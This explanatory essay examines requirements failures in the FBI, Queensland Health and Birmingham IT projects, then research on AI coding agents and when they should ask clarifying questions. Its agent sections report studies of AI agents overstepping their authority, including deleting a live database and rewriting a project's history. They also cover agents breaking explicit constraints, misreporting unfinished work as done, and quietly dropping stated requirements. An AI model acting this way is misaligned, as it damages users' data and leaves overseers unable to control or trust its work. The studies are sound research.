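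SAIC delivered the first version on schedule in December 2003. The FBI rejected it because it was not a working system and did not meet the requirements. According to the Inspector General, the FBI had not known until then that the software needed significant changes, although its own reviewers had warned within months of Trilogy's start that nobody had documented the requirements. The FBI listed 17 problems, and after these were corrected, security and records management still needed significant work. The FBI reduced the next version to a test of whether supervisors could approve documents electronically. It cancelled the project in March 2005, after three years and $170 million, according to the Inspector General's 2006 audit of *Pre-Acquisition Planning* for Sentinel, its replacement. The original budget for the software had been $119.2 million. Agents still had to use ACS and paper files,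 which made it harder to search and share the FBI's information.

The auditors listed poorly defined requirements first among eight causes, but did not say how much each had contributed. The contract reimbursed SAIC's costs and set no firm milestones or penalties. Fifteen people held key IT posts on Trilogy in about three years. Engineers who reviewed the Virtual Case File in January 2004 found 37 basic design flaws. In one, a server's backup stood directly beneath it, so a spilled soda could have disabled both. They thought the FBI had focused too much on what the system should achieve for users and too little on how to build it, a fault that more elicitation would not have corrected.

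The Inspector General advised the FBI to freeze its critical requirements before signing another contract. If the FBI had done so in June 2001, it would have frozen the request for a web interface. It needed to hold the workshops first, and even then the September attacks would have forced some changes. Leahy complained that Congress had paid for a system, "not for learning what has to be built". The auditors thought the project had helped the FBI define its requirements, but they expected little of the software to be useful.

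The FBI's chief information officer cited a smaller project as proof that his reorganised department could do better. The department had identified, ranked and frozen the requirements for a system to write and distribute intelligence reports, then built it in six months for $350,000. But that system was much simpler, and the FBI had adapted it from an existing one.

### Queensland Health's payroll

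The supplier of LATTICE, Queensland Health's old payroll system, had announced that it would stop supporting the system after June 2008. In December 2007 the state government signed a contract with IBM that included a quick, temporary replacement. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013), led by the retired judge Richard Chesterman, later examined what went wrong. The contract called for a system with only the basic functions of paying, rostering and managing staff, but Queensland Health needed it to pay everyone the right amount on time.

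Nobody disputed that need, but the specification had to include the many rules that determined the right amount. IBM received A$910,355 to work out the requirements in two weeks, later extended to four. It held workshops with Queensland Health staff, but nobody made sure in writing that the participants understood what they were supposed to achieve. IBM's representatives pressed for minimal functions, which caused friction.

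To save time, IBM started from the state Department of Housing's payroll system and looked for differences. Housing had a few groups of pay rules, and Queensland Health had 221. Housing also had no rostering and did not use Workbrain, the program that was to interpret Queensland Health's pay rules. IBM had recorded its assumption that the Housing system covered Queensland Health's minimum requirements, and the commission found no sign that anyone had properly checked it. The assumption was false, so a specification built on it was bound to leave out rules the payroll needed.

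The payroll clerks were an obvious source of this information, because they used LATTICE every fortnight. Chesterman thought observing them was a good way, perhaps the best, to establish the requirements. Two IBM witnesses accepted that "sitting down with a payroll clerk at the computer" would have been part of a full study. IBM had not done it because it would have taken too long, and one of the witnesses had assumed Queensland Health already had the information. These opinions support observing users, but they were formed afterwards, about a method nobody had tried on the project.

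A Queensland Health manager also knew that something was wrong, writing in an email at the time that he had little confidence that IBM understood the organisation's needs. It was his job to make sure that it did. He knew that IBM would rely on a document about Queensland Health's requirements, but did not warn IBM against doing so. Chesterman found him negligent.

Each side also had a convenient belief about who was responsible for unstated requirements. State officials seem to have thought that because IBM had agreed to deliver a payroll system, it had to deliver one that paid people correctly, even if they had not told it all the rules. IBM argued that a software developer can learn what correct pay is only from the customer. Chesterman called the State's view "folly", but he also rejected IBM's argument, because IBM had presented itself as experienced with such systems and was designing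 this one as well as building it.

The parties agreed to about 220 variations to the contract, and many gave "missed" requirements as the reason. Some of the costliest that the commission described were these:

| Variation | Reason | Cost to the State |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A delay of six and a half weeks that IBM attributed to its customer | A$1.88 million |
| 184 | To settle what the system should include | A$9 million |
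| 202 | To move the launch from November 2009 to March 2010 | A$1.85 million |
| 204 and 206 | Events after November 2009, such as new pay agreements | A$1.58 million |
| 210 and 220 | New legislation | A$1.80 million |

Only the last two rows involve needs that changed. The State mostly knew about such changes when it signed variation 184, but left them out because it expected the system to be running before they took effect. Variation 184 was supposed to end the arguments over scope, but at least six more variations followed. The State seems to have paid for the delay in variation 202 because it did not want to launch close to Christmas, a problem it could have foreseen in June.

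Problems with the requirements appeared within about six months of the project's start, and users testing the system later found thousands of defects. The parties then argued over whether each defect was a fault in IBM's work or a requirement that Queensland Health had missed. A table tracing every requirement to its design and its test could have settled these arguments, but the parties never agreed on one. IBM eventually drew up a version, which Queensland Health said did not cover all its requirements.

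The parties also relaxed the conditions for launching the system, so that testing could end even if certain serious defects remained, as long as there was a plan for managing them. An experienced tester warned that the system probably had more major defects that his tests were not designed to find. It nevertheless went live on 14 March 2010, after ten aborted attempts. Many staff received the wrong pay or none. The State's payments to IBM for the system had risen from A$6.2 million to A$25.7 million. Even after repairs, about 1,000 employees had to process data for each fortnight's pay, and the expected cost over the next eight years was A$1.2 billion.

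The commission blamed poor requirements work for much of the rise in price. Better elicitation would probably have prevented many of the defects, but it would not have been enough to prevent the harm in March 2010, because the people who approved the launch already knew of serious defects. They went ahead because they feared that LATTICE would fail, but they had not properly assessed that risk or the risk of launching with the defects. The elicitation was so poor partly because it was rushed. The State had put off replacing LATTICE until it felt it had no time left, and IBM had offered a faster schedule than its main rival.

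### Birmingham's finance system

Birmingham City Council set out in 2019 to replace its SAP finance system with Oracle Fusion, a standard package that runs online. The most detailed account of the requirements is CNews' *Город-миллионник остановил переезд с SAP на Oracle* (2026), a Russian trade article based on reporting by The Register. It explains that the council had modified and extended its SAP system over the years. By 2020 it was clear that standard Oracle software could not simply replace it. Some of those modifications probably met needs that nobody had written down anywhere else.

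The council went live in April 2022. CNews reports that it then made numerous additions to the software, including one to match bank records with the council's accounts, and that the system stopped producing legally required reports. The council decided to start again with Oracle, dropping its custom additions and choosing a ready-made program for matching bank records. It may have concluded that it had never needed some of the features it had asked for, or only that custom software was too risky.

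A false assumption about the council's data also contributed. The council called the "poor quality of data" loaded into the new system a major failing of the first attempt, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Even with a correct specification for matching payments to accounts, the results can be unreliable if the records are wrong, just as the clinic's reminders fail when phone numbers are out of date.

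Finance staff were probably best placed to know what the old system did for them, but knowing about a problem was not enough. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council over troubled IT programme*, the council's auditors, Grant Thornton, described a culture in which "either bad news was not welcome, or officers felt uncomfortable to communicate bad news". Better interview questions would have drawn little from officers who were afraid to answer them. The Stack also reports that the officers were ill-equipped to test whether the software was ready, and that all the suppliers involved had approved the launch.

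Auditors put the cost at about £109 million, compared with an original £19 million, according to TheBusinessDesk's *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m*. In June 2023 the council's cabinet believed another £46 million would fix the urgent problems. For more than two years, the system could not account reliably for cash and income without a lot of manual work. By January 2026 the forecast cost up to 2027/28 had reached £144 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project*.

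The wider harm is harder to measure, because the cost of the council's bankruptcy cannot simply be added to the cost of the software. In September 2023 the council issued a section 114 notice, declaring that it could not balance its budget. PQ Magazine's *IT fiasco exposed in new report* counts the Oracle failures among the causes. Brackley and Leaver (2024), in *Value for money and accountability*, argue that public attention first went to a possibly overstated equal pay liability, and away from the Oracle failure and the pressure on services. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that their report was inaccurate and misleading about the firm's role.

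Computer Weekly's *Auditor: 2026 till Birmingham recovers from botched Oracle project* reports that the auditors found the main failures were in governance and in understanding risk. More careful elicitation could have identified what the modified SAP system did and which records needed correcting, but it would not have made senior managers act on what they learned. The council's later experience also suggests that identifying a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed. In January 2026, almost four years after the first launch, a Grant Thornton consultant told councillors that the process for ensuring that finance data were ready for the new system was still not well established. The relaunch was then due in July and might slip to September. Pravda.ru's *Five of seven Birmingham City Council commissioners depart* has since reported that the government-appointed commissioner for the Oracle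 work is leaving, his task "completed", but this does not necessarily mean that the system is live.

### Inferring causes from failures

Inquiries are good at tracing events within one project. The Queensland commission had contracts, emails and testimony, so it could follow a requirement from the workshop that missed it to the payment for adding it later. But Chesterman wrote that many witnesses claimed not to remember important events and that some answers were dishonest. The label "missed requirement" also affected who paid, because IBM could charge for a missed requirement but had to correct its own faults. The number of variations is therefore a poor measure of how many misunderstandings there were.

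Investigators' findings also depend on what they were asked to examine. The FBI's auditors assessed Trilogy against its targets for schedule, cost and performance. The Queensland commission was set up to examine procurement, contracts, project management and the rise in price. Grant Thornton reviewed whether Birmingham had got value for money. None of them was asked to compare the users' needs with the specification, so each was likely to find more evidence about management than about elicitation.

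The most serious limit is that governments investigate failures and rarely look as closely at projects that work. Suppose 80 of 100 large projects start with vague requirements, and a quarter of projects fail whether their requirements are vague or clear. Inquiries into the 25 failures would find vague requirements in 20, even though vagueness had made no difference. Chesterman remarked that Queensland's problems with scope were not uncommon in projects of this kind, and some of the other projects with those problems presumably succeeded.

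The Inspector General found that the FBI had lacked specific requirements for every part of Trilogy, and the contracts for computers and networks were of the same type as the software contract. Yet the FBI finished installing the new computers and networks in April 2004, just before the original deadline, though about $100 million over budget. Poor requirements may do less damage when a client is buying computers than when it is changing how thousands of people work. To test this, researchers would need to study successful projects as thoroughly as the Queensland commission studied a failed one, and that inquiry had a budget of A$5 million.

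## What instructions to AI agents leave out

Suppose the clinic's manager had typed the same request, "a text to every patient the day before", to an AI agent instead of sending it to a software firm. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files and running commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes an action, a surrounding program called the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model has finished. The manager's request is still a stated requirement that can differ from her need in the same ways as before, but she now has no analyst to ask her how a slot ends up unused.

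### The agent and the analyst

The agent has some advantages. It can read every file that the manager lets it open, so it could go through years of the diary where the analyst read one month. It can also write a working draft in minutes, and the manager loses little if she throws the draft away. But it usually deals with one person, and it has no view of the workplace beyond what somebody has recorded. It might fare as follows with the analyst's discoveries:

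| What the analyst learned | How he learned it | Whether the agent could |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent at nine miss people who book later for the next day | Checking the specification against the requirement | Yes, from booking times in the diary |
| Patients can cancel only by phone | The manager and a leaflet | Yes, if it has the leaflet |
| 12 of 30 absent patients had rung without an answer | The phone system's log | Only if somebody gives it the log |
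| 40 of 200 phone numbers are out of date | The receptionists tried them | Partly, from texts that fail |
| Two slots a day stay free for emergencies | He offered one to a caller | Possibly, but in the diary they look like wasted slots |
| The phone rings unanswered while a patient is at the desk | He watched | No |

Where records exist, the agent could do at least as well as the analyst. It would do worst on habits and tacit knowledge, which are rarely recorded. It would also never meet the receptionists, so it would consider their objection to cancelling by text only if the manager passed it on.

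The analyst and the agent also treat gaps in the request differently. The manager has not settled when the texts should go out, what a patient with two appointments on one day should get, or whether to text people who have asked the clinic not to. The agent has to decide each of these to produce a program that runs. An analyst makes such choices too, but he writes them in a specification that the manager can read and dispute, while the agent's choices may appear only in the code.

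Agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of software developers working with coding agents, and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in about 3% of its turns. Many turns may not have needed a question, since the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds.

A request is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that matters to the person who made it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of the wording, whereas underspecification depends on what other information the agent has, so the same request can be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. Any receptionist at a clinic understands "the next free appointment" to exclude the emergency slots, but an agent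 with only the diary cannot tell. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a pending request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. The user might have wanted to reject the request or simply to hear about it.

### Which gaps a model fills correctly

Filling gaps without asking is harmless when the guess is right. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models guess right. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They wrote instructions that each stated only 10 of the 20, and checked whether three models met the other 10. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time.

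| Unstated requirements | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Taken from instructions that developers had written | 65.2% |
| Conditional, applying only in some circumstances | 22.9% |

The models were good at what nearly everyone wants and poor at special cases, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Without instructions, an agent at the clinic might well include the patient's name and appointment time in the text message, but fail to send one immediately to someone who books late.

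The third row suggests that many of the words developers write ask for things a model would do anyway. Like clients talking to analysts, developers cannot easily tell what is safe to leave out, and with a model, what is safe to leave out can also change without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2024, one version was 48% less likely than its predecessor to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues examined, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

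Writing down every requirement only partly solves the problem. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met 98.7% of them. With 19 stated together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta, met 79.7%. Newer models may handle longer lists. But Yang and colleagues also searched automatically for the requirements worth stating, which raised average accuracy by 3.8% and cut the length of the instructions by more than 40%.

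A language model proposed the study's candidate requirements, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three human judges thought important. The study therefore measures only how well models guess what a reasonable person might want from a common task. For a request like "a text to every patient the day before", the requirements would probably not include a waiting list for cancelled slots.

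The effect also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares instructions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is missing or vague. Without a clear goal, agents finished far fewer tasks. Without clear context, they used more computation, possibly because they had to search for the right data. Without a clear constraint, their completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the constraint fell by 73 points. If the manager forgot to mention that some patients have refused texts, she would probably get a working program that texted those patients too.

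An agent may also skip a requirement it has identified. *TestJack* (2026), which presents a method for checking coding-agent benchmarks, offers two possible reasons. Training that rewards a model for passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test covers, and harnesses often instruct agents to make minimal changes. These are explanations rather than findings, but they mean researchers cannot infer from an omission that the requirement was unclear.

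*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related failure and defines it with Zave and Jackson's formula. The agent considers a design that meets a stated requirement but settles on one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. Its argument may rest on premises it added itself. At the clinic, an agent might consider texting late bookers at once, then decide not to text them, reasoning that people remember appointments they made the day before. That premise is a fairly plausible environment assumption, but the manager never agreed to it and may never see it.

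### What developers object to

Experiments like these show what happens when researchers remove something on purpose. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in ordinary use, drawing on 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, from 1,639 public code repositories. A language model read each whole session and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, with quotations from the conversation as evidence. A second pass discarded records that the quotations did not support, which removed almost half and left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

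The language model then labelled each episode with what had gone wrong and why. An episode could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Cause the researchers highlight, with its share of these episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated | 38.33% | Failure to follow a clear instruction, 73.68% |
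| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Underspecified instruction, 44.10% |
| It reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Impossible to tell, 48.17% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Impossible to tell, 49.50% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Acting before gathering enough information, 41.01% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.20% | Widening the task, 66.99% |
| It ran a command wrongly | 2.87% | |

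The second row is closest to the misunderstandings that analysts try to prevent. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled, a mistake it would have avoided by asking one question.

However, only 44.10% of the misreadings came from an underspecified instruction, or about 12% of all episodes. Broken constraints were more common, and most of them happened after the developer had given a clear instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. Another agent turned a small database change, meant to allow empty values in one column, into a full migration. Better elicitation would not have helped in such cases, because the agent already had the requirement.

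Across all types of trouble, the language model labeled an underspecified instruction as a cause in 15.36% of episodes. If its labels are right, perfect elicitation could have prevented at most about that share, plus some of the 26.85% of episodes whose cause the model could not determine. The labels are far from certain, since they matched the experts' agreed answer on causes 72% of the time, and the two experts had agreed with each other only 65% of the time. The label "failure to follow a clear instruction" also describes what happened without explaining it, as "inherent communication flaws" did in the NaPiRE survey. But a log can show that the instruction was given, which rules out a missing requirement as the cause.

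Broken constraints made up 49.49% of episodes in command-line tools, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 32.26% in tools built into a code editor. From February 2025 to April 2026, the later part of the study, episodes became rarer relative to the number of messages, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward writing correct code more than following a developer's instructions, because correctness is easier to measure.

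### What the logs leave out

These counts include only trouble that a developer noticed and mentioned. A developer who quietly rewrites a bad line leaves no objection in the log, and one who gives up may leave no log at all. Tang and colleagues think developers complain more reliably about broken constraints than about small coding errors, which they may simply fix. Broken constraints may therefore lead the table partly because people object to them more readily.

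Session logs can show that an agent's result differs from the developer's request, but, like Lutz's records of spacecraft errors, they almost never show that the request itself differed from what she needed. A case counts as the agent misreading intent only if the developer knows what she wanted and sees that she did not get it.

The people in these sessions are also mostly developers working on their own code. They can read what the agent has written and are often the client, the user and the analyst at once. A clinic manager would notice fewer of the agent's choices, and she would be relying partly on guesses about her receptionists.

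### Requests that grow during the work

Developers rarely put the whole task in the first message. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to assistants in their code editors. Only 5.86% asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. Another 7.21%, such as "Nope, still gray," redirected an assistant whose output ran but missed what the developer meant.

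The researchers call this progressive specification, and it resembles working with a prototype. Developers made some corrections because the assistant had departed from their intent, and others because their goals or the system around the code had changed. The percentages do not show that developers could have said more at the start. Developers start a program once and revise it many times, so requests for changes would outnumber requests for new code even if every first message were complete.

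Developers who correct an agent as they go lose time and discard work. The September 2026 version of SWE-chat covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Developers using Claude Code objected to its output after about 46% of their messages, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that something had failed. Counting interruptions, the figure was 50.2%. Across all the agents that Baumann and colleagues recorded, developers saved 59.4% of the code the agents wrote to the project. Most of the rest was code that developers decided not to keep.

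The discarded 40% is a poor measure of misunderstanding, because a developer may ask for a draft intending to throw it away. The survival rate was lower, at 44.3%, in the first version of the collection, released in April 2026. By September the collection included a wider range of agents and over three times as many repositories, so the increase need not mean that agents had improved. Both survival rates are too high, because developers who abandoned a session's output entirely never saved the log.

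These studies agree partly because they share data sources. The 20,574 sessions include an early version of SWE-chat, and the rest came through the same export tool as the sessions in *Programming by Chat*. All the studies cover people who chose to publish their logs.

### What the agent may do

An ordinary program does only what its developers have written, so a specification of its behaviour also limits it. An agent chooses its actions as it works. If the clinic's manager tells it to "check that the reminders work", it could text all 200 patients in next week's diary. That would test the reminders, but it would also send 200 people a puzzling message. Her instruction describes the result she wants, but she also cares about what the agent does to achieve it.

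Requirements for an agent have to include the authority that the requester delegates to it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, lists limits on action and autonomy among the things developers need to establish. Requirements engineering accounted for the smallest share of the research it covers, and testing for the largest.

Ji and colleagues break delegated authority down into an action, an object and an environment. They took these from a model of access control by NIST, the US standards body, in which a computer system needs all three, along with the identity of whoever is asking, to decide whether to allow something. The manager's instruction leaves all three open:

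| Part of the authority | Left open by "check that the reminders work" | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read the code, or send texts? | Send one text |
| Object | To whom? | To the clinic's own mobile phone |
| Environment | With the live diary or a copy? | With a copy |

To find out which of these matters most, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old file or undoing a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction specified the action and its object and how much damage a mistake could do, but kept the correct action the same. They tested five combinations of model and harness and let the agents act without approval.

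The agents went beyond their authority in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Whether the instruction named the object exactly mattered most. When it did, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction could fit several objects, as "the old one" might, this fell to 8.6%. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They were also hardly more cautious when a mistake would be serious, acting in 64.0% of those runs and in 65.5% of the others.

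These rates come from simulated systems and deliberately vague instructions, with no colleague to consult and no human approval, so they do not predict how often real agents do harm. Ji and colleagues also used small versions of some companies' models. But similar accidents have happened in practice. In 2026 an agent working for the company PocketOS was reportedly handling a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting car-rental businesses that relied on the data.

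Developers do set limits for agents. In *Programming by Chat*, 6.14% of messages dealt with how the assistant should behave, such as "only analyze; do not modify the code" or "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me". Other messages gave the agent more freedom, such as "you decide". But agents do not always keep to stated limits. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes in the larger study caused damage that was hard to undo, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's unsaved work.

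The requester also needs a way to find out what the agent did. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, often by claiming to have finished something it had not. Requiring it to record its actions would help. Ge and colleagues describe a research system at Anthropic that, according to its users, missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether its searches, choice of sources or tools were at fault until they had it record each step.

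Ji and colleagues recommend that the harness or operating system enforce the most important limits, by blocking dangerous actions or requiring approval. Approval works only if people consider each request. The paper cites a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission, which could mean that most requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse would give people fewer requests to read.

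The clinic could give the agent a copy of the diary with invented phone numbers. The agent could then test the reminders repeatedly without texting patients, and the clinic wouldn't have to rely on the agent's obedience or the manager's attention. But no text would fail because a patient had changed numbers, so the agent would have no sign that 40 of the real numbers were out of date.

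## When an agent should ask, and what

Some of the trouble between people and coding agents starts when a request leaves open a choice that one question could have settled. To benefit from asking, an agent has to notice the open choice, decide whether it is worth a question, and phrase the question so that the requester can answer it. It then has to use the answer, write down what it intends to build, and have the requester confirm it.

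### From an open choice to a confirmed specification

In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a system that follows these steps for engineers who write requirements for machines such as cars and robots. It translates requirements from English into signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. In their example, an engineer wants signal x₂ to decrease for 30 seconds if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds.

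The system first looks for missing times, numbers and conditions. It notices that the size of the decrease is missing, asks for it, and gets the answer 0.5. A language model rewrites the requirement to include the answer, and the system checks the new version in the same way until it finds nothing missing. It then looks for wording with more than one reading. To work out what to ask, it writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares them with the requirement. This leads it to ask when the 30 seconds begin, and the engineer answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces this formula:

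F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

F means "at some time in the interval" and G means "at every time in the interval". The paper defines both intervals as counting from the start of the recording, so the formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 for the first 30 seconds. The engineer wanted x₂ to fall by 0.5, starting when x₁ crossed the threshold. The questions were sensible and the answers were clear, but the formula doesn't match either answer. The engineer can check each rewritten requirement but not the final formula. If the system also translated that formula back into English, the engineer could catch the mistake.

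In a human evaluation, the system clarified 93.8% of defective requirements, and over 93% of its questions were effective. The questioning worked well, but the example shows that a later step can still lose the answer.

### What a question is worth

An agent that asked about every open choice would waste the requester's time. Decision theory offers a rule for when to ask:

expected loss from acting on the best guess − expected loss after the answer > cost of the question

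Suppose the clinic's agent guesses that patients do not need to reply to the reminder texts. There is a 30% chance that the manager wants them to, and adding replies later would take 60 minutes, so guessing loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average. A question would take 5 minutes and a correct answer would prevent that loss, so asking saves 13 minutes on average.

Now suppose the agent is unsure how to word the text. It again has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, but changing the wording takes only 10 minutes. The expected loss is 3 minutes, less than the 5 minutes a question takes, so the agent should write a draft and show it to the manager. With these odds, asking saves time on average only if a mistake would take more than about 17 minutes to correct.

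The calculation assumes the answer is correct. If the manager's answer is wrong one time in five, the expected loss after asking is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, and the question saves only one minute.

It also assumes that somebody notices a wrong guess. If the agent fails to text patients who book late, the manager may never find out. She will then spend no time on rework, but the clinic could lose a slot every week for years. The loss in the formula would then have to include those slots.

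Finally, building first and correcting later is an easy way to learn what the requester wants only when the agent can undo its mistakes. It can rewrite a draft, but it cannot recall a message that it has sent to 200 patients.

The value of a question changes during the work. A wrong guess is harder to correct once other parts of the program depend on it, but an agent that asks immediately may ask for something it could have found in the files. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research in which people's performance on a task depended on when somebody interrupted them. The same paper traces the theory of the value of information to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and notes that Rao and Daumé used it to rank clarifying questions in 2018.

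Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply the rule. They define the value of acting now, and the value of a question q, as

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is a possible meaning of the request, b(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if the requester meant θ. The first sum is over meanings and the second is over possible answers y, where b_y is the agent's probabilities after answer y. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

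The researchers tested the rule on guessing games, choosing flights and shopping from vague requests. In one game, the model had to identify either an animal or a disease, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal. The rule led the model to ask more questions about the disease. A common alternative has the model ask until its confidence passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes.

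With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 in the guessing game, against 3.65 for the best alternative, which the researchers had tuned for the task. At a penalty of 0.10, however, the rule scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when an agent that never asked would have scored 0. A model with accurate probabilities would not, on average, do worse by following the rule than by never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

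*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) casts further doubt on such estimates. It tested a related rule, under which a model lists up to five readings of what the user needs and asks a question if it expects the answer to make one reading sufficiently more likely. Among the questions that passed this test, the model's estimates of their value had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a judge's scores. An agent given only a limit on interruptions per session asked about as many questions and got better results. The tested rule considered only certainty, not the consequences of a mistake, so these results do not refute the full rule, although that rule also relies on a model's estimates of its own uncertainty.

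*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) needs no judge because it uses problems that a computer can solve exactly. The agent must plan from a brief and some records, while an operator knows other facts, such as a standing rule that appears in no record. A program calculates how much each missing fact could improve the best plan, which shows whether a question was worth asking. This works only when the researchers already know all the relevant facts.

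None of these methods helps with a choice the agent has not noticed. Dong and colleagues gave their models a preset list of questions and actions. If the clinic's agent is certain that patients miss appointments because they forget, it will calculate that asking about the phone line is worth nothing.

### Choosing between questions

Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as

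I(G; A | Q, x) = E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

where G is the user's goal, x is everything the agent has seen so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the possible answers.

Suppose the manager wants the texts to go out at 9 a.m., noon, 5 p.m. or 8 p.m., and the agent considers each equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would determine the time. Asking "Before 3 p.m.?" leaves two possibilities either way, so the agent gains 1 bit. Asking "At 8 p.m.?" determines the time a quarter of the time but otherwise leaves three possibilities, so the agent gains about 0.8 bits on average. Asking "What time?" gains the agent all 2 bits.

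But information gain doesn't measure how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose the agent also thinks there is a 10% chance that some patients have refused texts. Asking about this would gain only about 0.5 bits. A wrong sending time takes a minute to fix, but texting people who have refused might take two hours to sort out. Guessing would therefore waste an expected 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 minutes on the sending time and 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes on refusals. If a question takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask about refusals and guess the time.

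Deng and colleagues used information gain to train a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. Calculating it exactly would require covering every possible goal and answer, so they instead measured how probable the model found the user's true goal before and after each exchange, and rewarded the increase. Staying silent earned zero. During training, a language model played the user and held the hidden details. It revealed information only in response to specific and relevant questions, because otherwise the model being trained could have earned rewards for vague ones.

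The researchers tested the trained model on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It raised the average share of tasks completed by five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model almost five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average fell slightly to 23.0%. As the researchers allowed more questions, success eventually levelled off or fell.

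The gains are uncertain because there were only 165 test tasks. Only 50 of them were airline tasks, so a single task changes the airline score by two percentage points. Missing information was a minor problem for the smallest agent, which completed 18% of tasks when it had the user's full goal at the start and 15.4% when it did not.

### Which missing details matter

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which details matter most when a bug report omits many at once. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects with tests to check each solution. GPT-5 rewrote each problem description in three ways, leaving out different kinds of information. A coding agent based on the open model Seed OSS 36B then tried to solve a sample of 700 of these rewritten problems without asking any questions. Its success rate was 43.8% with the full descriptions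 and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

The researchers estimated how much each kind of detail contributed to success. They also counted what was missing from 112 of the original descriptions that experts had rated as badly underspecified:

| Detail | Share of the estimated influence on success | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 34% | 65% or 33% |
| How to implement the solution | 18% | 37% |
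| Software version and settings | 16% | 3% |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 14% | 12% |
| What should happen instead | 11% | 33% or 65% |
| Outside references | 7% | 15% |

Two rows have alternative figures because the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of the descriptions and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps these figures. The researchers conclude that the details people most often omit are not the ones that matter most. If the table is right, this is largely wrong, because error information is both the most influential and the most often missing. The five descriptions in the appendix do not show which version is right, since expected behaviour is missing from four and error information from three. The ranking by influence is also tentative, because the margins of error overlap.

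An influential detail is no use to the agent if the requester cannot supply it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full description contained the answer and the shortened one did not. They then compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones, and found that answerable questions tended to have four features:

- They ask for something the user can see, such as an error report, rather than the program's internal workings.
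- They ask for a precise value. "Which Python version?" is easier to answer than "What is the optimal version?"
- They ask for a small example instead of a description of the whole system.
- They ask the user to do something and report the result, instead of predicting what would happen.

The clinic analyst's question "Which slot went unused most recently?" has the first three features.

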